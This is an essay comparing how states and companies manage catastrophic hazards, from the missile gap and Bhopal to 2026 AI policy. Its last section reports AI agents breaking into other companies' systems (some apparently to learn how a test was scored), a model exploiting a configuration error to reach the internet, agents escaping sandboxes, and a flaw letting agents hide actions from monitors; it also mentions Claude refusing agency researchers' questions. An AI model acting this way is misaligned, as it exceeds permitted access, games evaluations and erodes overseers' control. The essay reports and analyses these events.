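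In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now think there were about four. The United States was ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of the supposed Soviet lead.

Many people sincerely believed in the missile gap. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and Soviet secrecy made the claim hard to disprove. Officials would also have faced far more blame for dismissing a real threat than for exaggerating a false one.

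A false claim about a rival's AI could last longer than one about its planes or missiles. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than these weapons, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Each side could therefore believe that it was falling behind, or that it could win a war.

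Rendall and colleagues also warn that racing could provoke the rival. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the second state responds. The rival's 50% chance of a lead in the worked case might therefore result partly from the state's own racing. If that chance would be only 20% without the provocation, holding back would cost $120 billion and would be the better choice for the state.

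### Who gains from urgency?

AI companies have warned the US government for years about a race with China. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

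Transformer's article, which draws on research with Cambridge University AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes defense contractors making similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI received a $249 million defense contract in 2022, and the Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Both Wang's company and the officials who ran AI programs gained from the alarm, though this doesn't prove that he was wrong about China.

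Companies also cite China to resist safety rules. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by Andreessen's investment firm warned that the bill would let China take the lead. A year later, OpenAI's suggestions to the government for a national AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. According to contributors to Lawfare, lobbyists used the same argument when they asked Congress to block state AI laws.

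Politicians also describe AI as a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win against China. A legislator who shares that goal has a ready reason to reject any rule that might slow American companies down.

But people also use the rivalry to argue for restrictions. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, cites the danger from China in calling for tighter controls on chip exports, while the chipmaker Nvidia argues that America will win by selling its technology to the world. Both arguments rest on the same rivalry, so it can't show which policy is better.

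Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China doesn't appear to be racing toward AGI. They say most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that its leaders haven't made it a national priority. China's main AI program is meant to get businesses to use the technology. They think the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against oversight.

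This is good evidence about China's public plans, but a secret project might not show up in them. Several Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI, and Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. China's latest five-year plan also mentions exploring ways to develop general AI. Even if China isn't racing now, it could start later, so American officials have a reason to worry about a lead that doesn't yet exist. Transformer isn't entirely disinterested, since its main funder works on reducing global catastrophic risks.

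### Caution as an advantage

Rivalry can also give a state reasons to be careful. A military needs weapons that follow orders, so a security official might regard an AI system that escaped human control as a threat, much like a hostile army. A country could win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built, and Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers should treat loss of control as one of the main dangers of a race, alongside war and defeat.

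In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the think tank RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that managing AI risk well could help a country compete. He expects accidents to become common as businesses and governments adopt AI, so a country's long-run success would depend on how much of the benefit remains after the losses. For example, a country that gained $200 billion a year from AI but lost $80 billion to accidents would be worse off than one that gained $150 billion and lost $10 billion. The second country could overtake the first even if it had adopted AI later.

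Jackson's argument is strongest for frequent accidents. A country that suffers several a year will notice the harm carelessness does. But a country that takes a 2% risk of catastrophe will probably never suffer one, and meanwhile it will be ahead of more careful countries. Jackson argues that resilience matters even more as the risks grow more severe, and could become necessary for national survival, but a government would have to believe this before the catastrophe.

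Jackson also focuses more on how countries use AI than on how companies develop it. A government that followed his advice could make its own power grid and hospitals more resilient while still allowing a project that might harm everyone else.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the US Department of Defense punished an AI company for insisting on limits to military use. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, that Anthropic was one of four companies that signed contracts of up to $200 million each with the department in July 2025. The department wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, which it thought current models weren't reliable enough to control, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of their rights.

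After the negotiations failed, President Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He formally did so on March 3 under two laws. Officials normally reserve this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The article also cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Claude during the war with Iran.

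Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The appeals court accepted that the Department of War had reasonable grounds for concern. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic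 had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The court also decided to resolve ambiguities in the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake, which weakened its check on officials.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged it to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided, though Morse thought it would probably agree (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The same day, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. He complained that the company prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions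 much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it asked for.

The dispute is only weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because neither exception was meant to prevent a worldwide disaster. Both sides also raised concerns about Claude's reliability. Anthropic worried that it would make mistakes with weapons, and the department worried that it would refuse an order. The department also has a reasonable democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. Still, in this case a company wanted to rule out a use that it considered unsafe, and the state tried to make it allow that use.

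Seventeen former national security officials, from both Republican and Democratic administrations, asked the appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. They also thought that losing access to Anthropic's models would weaken the United States in its competition with China, and so cited that rivalry as a reason to leave the safeguards alone.

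The punishment may not have deterred Anthropic much. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute, and investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts would find it harder to refuse. By May the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

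## When states and companies run the same hazard, which is safer?

States and companies have both run power plants, waterworks, mines and laboratories for decades, so these facilities offer far more evidence than AI does about which takes more care. If states take fuller account of harm than companies do, state-owned facilities should pollute less and kill fewer people.

### American power plants, hospitals and waterworks

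*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) uses federal records to compare how often public and private facilities broke two environmental laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

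| | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities: monitoring violations | 29% more |
| Power plants and hospitals in violation: any sanction | 1% less likely |
| Power plants and hospitals in violation: a fine | 20% less likely |
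| Water utilities in violation: formal enforcement | 3% less likely |

A high-priority violation usually means a facility has exceeded a pollution limit, often persistently. A water utility commits a health violation if its water contains too much of a contaminant or if it skips a required treatment. It commits a monitoring violation if it fails to test the water properly or report the results on time.

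The percentages are relative, so the gaps are smaller than they look. In a given year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the clean-air rules, and public ownership raised the probability of a violation by about one percentage point. At a typical water utility, public ownership added 0.02 health violations a year, or one every fifty years.

Konisky and Teodoro think public managers find it harder to comply with the rules than private firms do. A firm can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to fund it. Public managers also have less to fear from breaking the rules, partly for the reasons Levinson gave for why officials respond weakly to fines. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, add that a regulator can't realistically close a town's only waterworks, and that fining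 it would punish the people the rules are supposed to protect.

A public agency may also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, repeatedly lost in court over its plan to build the Tellico Dam, which conflicted with environmental law. Congress then exempted the project. A government AI project could probably get an exemption even more easily if officials considered it vital to national security.

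The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public facilities is weaker than the evidence that those facilities commit more violations. Only the gap in fines is statistically significant, and the gaps of 1% and 3% could easily be due to chance. But when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that reports to federal air regulators, the difference in violations was no longer significant either, though public facilities still broke the rules more often.

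Something other than ownership might also explain the gaps. The researchers controlled for things like the size of a power plant or hospital, the source of a utility's water, and poverty in the surrounding county. But governments often provide services that no company wants to, so a public utility may have older pipes or dirtier water than these controls capture. The largest gap is in monitoring violations, which are harder to explain this way because a utility can test its water on time even if the water is dirty.

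In an earlier study of water utilities, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's results show several differences and broadly agree with their own. Even if they are right, governments shouldn't necessarily sell their waterworks. Konisky warns in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that privatization can bring its own problems, including a loss of accountability.

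### Who responds to punishment?

In a study of water pollution, the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson found that government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, while action against private facilities had no significant effect. The study, summarized in the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. Its findings contradict the idea that penalties mean little to public agencies.

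This counts against the view that officials don't respond to penalties, although a public manager might be responding to embarrassment rather than to the cost. It also doesn't prove that penalties fail to influence companies. A company that already takes care because it fears punishment may have little left to improve after a penalty, or the penalties may have been too small to matter.

Earnhart and Jacobson also found large differences among government facilities. Municipal sewage works exceeded pollution limits more often than private facilities, but other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, exceeded them less often. Sewage works must treat whatever a city sends them, and the researchers think forces beyond managers' control partly explain their record. So the type of facility may matter more than whether a government owns it.

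### Chinese coal mines

Chinese coal mines seem to provide much stronger evidence in favor of state ownership. According to Wang's *Regulating Death at Coalmines* (2006), almost ten times as many miners died per ton of coal in small township and village mines as in state mines. During the 1990s, 4,000 to 5,000 miners a year died in these small mines, about three quarters of all deaths in the industry.

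Much of this gap probably comes from differences in size and funding. Ventilation and gas monitors cost more per ton of coal in a small mine than in a large one, and many of the small mines had fewer than ten workers. State mines could also draw on the government's budget, which provided 1.15 billion yuan for their safety equipment between 1981 and 1985. Owners of small mines often expected the government to close their mines, so they sought quick profits and spent little on equipment that would take years to pay off. Most of their workers were farmers with hardly any training.

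The official figures could understate the gap, because owners of small mines hid deaths, often with the help of local officials. But measuring deaths per ton favors mechanized mines, which need fewer people underground to produce the same amount of coal. The small mines might compare less badly on deaths per worker.

Some of the small mines belonged to townships and villages rather than private owners. Local governments depended on them for jobs and taxes, and Wang reports that officials often ignored safety violations for this reason. Mines run by local state authorities also had consistently higher death rates than the largest state mines, even though the state owned both.

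State mines became less careful when they needed to make money. In the 1990s, after the government had removed subsidies and freed coal prices, they were supposed to spend 840 million yuan a year on ventilation and related precautions but spent only about 400 million. Yet the state had cut corners at least as badly as a company chasing profits in the late 1950s, when its mines faced no market pressure but it was racing to catch up with the industrial output of countries like Britain in Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. Coal production doubled in a single year, and deaths in state mines rose much faster, from around 700 a year to 5,098 in 1959 and 6,036 in 1960.

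American coal mines are nearly all private, yet in 2004 the United States had 0.03 deaths per million tons of coal, compared with 3.08 in China. Wang attributes much of the improvement in American mine safety to regulation, though he also notes that Chinese mines are deeper and contain more dangerous gas. *Characteristics of coal resources in China and statistical analysis and preventive measures* gives a Chinese rate of 0.044 for 2021, about a seventieth of the 2004 rate.

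China's government closed more than 50,000 small mines between 1997 and 2001 and strengthened its inspections. In *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, Wright (2021) is almost certain that the official figures reflect real improvement, but he also attributes it to economic development and changes in the labor market. The state may have contributed most by closing and inspecting mines, which it could do regardless of who owned them.

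Unlike a ten-person coal mine, the leading AI companies have plenty of money and expert staff, and they expect to be in business for years. The Chinese comparison may be more relevant to small developers who work with copies of powerful models than to whether a government should take over Anthropic or Google.

### Nuclear plants that had to earn a profit

If the pursuit of profit makes companies careless, stronger profit incentives should lead to more accidents. American nuclear power provides a test, because about half of the country's commercial reactors were sold after states began to deregulate electricity in the late 1990s. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that were not sold.

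The study doesn't compare state ownership with private ownership, because most of the utilities that sold their reactors were already private companies with shareholders. In American usage, "public utility" normally means a company that serves the public. Before the sales, regulators set the utilities' prices, usually at a level that covered their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profit if they ran the plants well.

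Hausman found that safety didn't get worse and may have improved. The reactors that changed hands had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity, which could have created more opportunities for accidents.

The improvement may have been smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much weaker effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. But even no effect would be evidence against the fear that profit-seeking owners would neglect safety.

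Safety was profitable at these plants because a reactor makes money only while it is running. It costs much less to run than the coal and gas plants it competes with, so every unplanned shutdown is expensive. An AI company similarly loses money if a fault takes its chatbot offline. But a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon may be working well for every other customer, and the company would lose no sales unless somebody found out.

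Hausman stresses that this incentive depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that without one, limited liability would leave owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. She also warns that the result may not apply to a plant that is about to close, since its owner would have few future profits to protect.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

States also create hazards that companies would not create on their own. On April 2, 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of more than a million people, released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The laboratory was producing anthrax as a weapon, although four years earlier the Soviet Union had ratified a treaty banning biological weapons.

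Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet program who later defected to the United States, blamed the leak on a missing filter. He said workers removed a clogged filter from the exhaust of a machine that dried the spores. A supervisor left a note about it but didn't record it in the logbook, and the next shift started the machine without one. Alibek wasn't there and heard the story later, so the details are uncertain. The wind carried the spores south toward the edge of the city. If it had blown toward the center, the leak would probably have killed many more people.

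Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records. The government vaccinated tens of thousands of people without telling them that a weapons laboratory had caused the outbreak. American officials suspected a leak by 1980, but Soviet doctors visiting the United States in 1988 still blamed the meat, and some American scientists found their account plausible.

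The truth emerged only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. He had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the leak. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples from the KGB, and in 1993 they and their colleagues published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then found that on April 2 most of the victims had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the laboratory.

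In 1992, thirteen years after the deaths, Russia passed a law to improve the pensions of the victims' families. The weapons program continued after the leak and built a larger anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan.

The Soviet Union was a dictatorship, so its behavior is weak evidence of how a government facing elections and a free press would act. States can also give up dangerous programs voluntarily. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, partly because his advisers thought it had little military value. But the United States also hid dangers of its secret weapons work from people it affected, including those who lived near its nuclear tests.

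### The gas leak at Bhopal

The worst industrial accident in history happened at a company's plant. On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the business that ran it. Indian authorities eventually accepted compensation claims for more than 5,000 deaths, and campaigners put the toll at 15,000 or more.

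Water had entered a storage tank and set off a runaway chemical reaction. The tank's refrigeration system had been off for months, and the equipment for neutralizing or burning escaping gas wasn't ready. The plant was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. Hausman warned of much the same situation, in which an owner with few future profits to protect stops spending on safety. Sabotage by a worker, which Union Carbide blamed, would not explain why so much of the safety equipment was out of action.

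India's government took over the victims' claims by law and sued Union Carbide for more than $3 billion. In 1989 it settled for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people eventually compensated. Union Carbide had annual sales of more than $9 billion before the disaster, so it could have paid more without going bankrupt. The victims received so little partly because the government agreed to the amount on their behalf.

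The Indian Supreme Court upheld the settlement in 1991 and said the government should make up any shortfall. The government later asked for more money from Union Carbide and its new owner, Dow Chemical, but the court refused in 2023. In 2010 an Indian court sentenced seven former managers and employees of the Indian business to two years in prison. Union Carbide's former chairman, Warren Anderson, never stood trial.

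A company can pay far more when a powerful government insists. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which killed 11 workers and spilled oil along the American coast, cost BP more than $60 billion. BP was a bigger company than Union Carbide, but it had also harmed voters in a country where it did a lot of business.

Bhopal killed more than seventy times as many people as Sverdlovsk, but the death tolls depended on the wind, how much material escaped and how many people lived nearby, so they don't measure how careless Union Carbide and the Soviet military were. The difference in secrecy is more informative. After Sverdlovsk, the secret police confiscated the victims' medical records, and nobody outside a small part of the Soviet state could learn from the missing filter. Union Carbide had no such power, and Bhopal was front-page news around the world within days. Other countries could learn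 from the disaster, and in 1986 the US Congress required companies to tell local communities about the dangerous chemicals they kept.

A government research institute and the vaccine company Merial both worked with foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright in southern England. In 2007 the virus escaped and caused an outbreak in cattle. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains that carried waste from both laboratories. The institute, the company and the responsible government department had discussed replacing the drains for years, but nobody had funded the work. The democratic state and the private company both neglected the hazard, even though the same department also licensed and inspected work on the virus.

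### From common accidents to rare catastrophes

A good record on everyday safety doesn't guarantee that an organization will avoid a catastrophe. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers from BP and the rig's owner were visiting partly to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job. The skills that prevent falls and burns are different from those that prevent a blowout. Hausman could only presume that reactors with fewer small incidents were also less likely to suffer a disaster. The same presumption would be even weaker for AI, because a company could get very good at stopping its chatbot from insulting customers without learning to control a much more capable system.

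Even if everyday violations did predict catastrophes, the differences between public and private facilities would matter less than the decision whether to start a project. If a government ran the project in the worked case and was 20% more likely than the company to cause a disaster, the chance would rise from 2% to 2.4%, adding $80 billion to the expected harm. But a government that refused to start the project would prevent all of the original $400 billion. Konisky and Teodoro compared facilities that were already running, so their results can't show which owner would be more willing to give up a dangerous project.

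Disasters are too rare for their numbers to show whether states or companies are safer. If states and companies each ran 50 AI projects, with a 1% chance of disaster for each state project and 2% for each company project, the companies would have no more disasters than the states slightly more than half the time, despite being twice as dangerous. An ordinary statistical test would need about 2,300 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single disaster such as Bhopal or Sverdlovsk is therefore very little evidence about which is safer.

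Small failures can still be useful if somebody reports them. In Earnhart and Jacobson's study, municipal sewage works broke more pollution limits than private facilities but were much more diligent about reporting. When a hazard's first disaster could be the worst in history, an owner that has a few more minor accidents but reports them all might be safer than one that has a cleaner record but conceals some of its accidents.

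## How did companies and governments respond to AI danger in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The break-ins did little damage. Companies and governments learned of them at about the same time, which makes their responses useful to compare. A response is better evidence of care if it required a sacrifice, if somebody could enforce it, and if it came before serious harm.

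### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of holding back dangerous models until it had strong enough safeguards, and other leading companies followed with similar policies. The policies were voluntary, so Anthropic could rewrite its own. It had promised to define its fourth level of precautions in detail by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level precautions in May 2025, it had set only broad thresholds for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a later version of the policy had replaced the promise.

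In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This makes some sense, since pausing alone prevents little harm if a close rival would run the same risk anyway. But Anthropic kept its promise to pause only for when it has a big lead, which is also when it would give up the least by pausing. Anthropic lost nothing by making the change, which came before any of the year's known break-ins.

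### The break-ins

In the most serious case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, detected an intruder in its systems in July. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own AI had broken in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. These agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how a test they were taking was scored.

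Other companies soon reported similar incidents. On July 30 Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 past test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a security test. On September 18 Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

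Google disclosed the attacks only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, so the public learned of them about four months late. OpenAI, by contrast, reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. Companies can't confiscate hospital records as the Soviet government did after Sverdlovsk, but they can still withhold information from the public.

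None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* says they have had no significant consequences so far. But the incidents showed that several companies couldn't reliably confine the systems they were building.

### What OpenAI stopped

According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

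In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause it had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. Some used flaws unknown to OpenAI to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1.

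More flaws probably remained undiscovered. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organizations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

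OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the 11-day pause took up about an eighth of it. That is a real loss, but a company whose agents keep attacking other firms would have had to fix the problem eventually.

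OpenAI's decision in late September to halt the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is more impressive. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorized behavior. Holding back a model it had already paid to develop meant giving up sales. The company also acted before customers could use the model, but after the summer's break-ins had shown what OpenAI's agents might do.

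### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow their development of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, cooperation between industry and democratic governments on the pace of development, and coordination with China. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI made a similar commitment.

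On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits human values and intentions. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory.

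If, as he says, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could stop all development for six weeks of the year and still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress as the year before.

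Anthropic paused only pretraining, and in November it released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The pause was also partly meant to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A stolen model could be dangerous, but the weights are also among Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company would have good reason to guard them even if theft posed no danger to others.

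The worked case gives a rough way to judge such a delay. Halving the risk saves the company only $10 billion in expected losses, so a purely selfish company would accept a delay that halved the risk if it cost less than $10 billion. Only accepting a more expensive delay would show that the company was counting harm to other people. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what its delay costs or how much risk it removes.

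The promise to admit evaluators has also proved weaker than it sounded. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it an excellent commitment but says Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Asking for rules

Amodei also outlined a law in the essay that announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine models, and the authorities could block any that posed unacceptable risks. This went well beyond Anthropic's position in January, when the company favored starting with laws requiring companies to be open about their safety practices, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

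The law would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with no human involvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic wants the law to require this wait of every company. So far it has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

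OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. But as Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. For now it requires little of OpenAI beyond publishing its own perplexity scores, which the company considers commercially sensitive.

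### The American government

President Trump took nearly the opposite view, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing never to stifle AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Congressional Republicans followed his lead, and federal legislation largely stalled, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei and have a bill to outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

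On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court. Such an accord requires very little of a government, although a company that broke a promise made at the White House might get bad publicity.

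A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States had announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and hold a continuing dialogue on superintelligence. According to Axios, the next exchange was due by November. Amodei applauded the channel. Neither country had to give up any project, so this step too required little sacrifice. But an agreement to hold back would need trust, and warning each other about accidents is a sensible way to start building it.

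State governments had acted earlier. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing before release. The next year he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027.

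These laws bind companies, and legislators passed them before the summer's break-ins. They are quite weak. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, one millionth of what the company in the worked case is worth, and the law gives California no power to block a dangerous model. Companies can also treat compliance as a formality. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it takes more seriously.

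### Europe, China and Britain

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales. The largest fine for a company with sales of $100 billion would be $3 billion, which wouldn't deter it from a project worth $100 billion, though an order to withdraw the model might.

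The EU had postponed other parts of the same law six days before gaining these powers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* lists December 2027 and August 2028 as the new dates for duties on high-risk systems. That spared companies some expense, but these systems are mostly things like software for screening job applicants, so the delay is weak evidence of how the EU views catastrophe.

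China's government can impose burdens on companies quickly when it wants to. Its rules on AI services that imitate people took effect in July, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some of their custom agents as a result. But these rules deal with how people relate to chatbots, so they are poor evidence of how Beijing would treat a profitable project that might cause a disaster.

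Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave one of the strongest warnings by any head of government. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, said that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

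Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the compact would keep people in control of AI systems, let independent experts assess those systems, make developers report incidents, and direct AI toward public benefit. He has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

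The British government is not yet proposing to regulate AI developers. It wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it does plan cybersecurity reviews and legislation. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that the international plan needs the support of both the United States and China. Other governments can therefore block the plan, and a summit is nearly a year away, even though the British government thinks control of AI may be slipping away.

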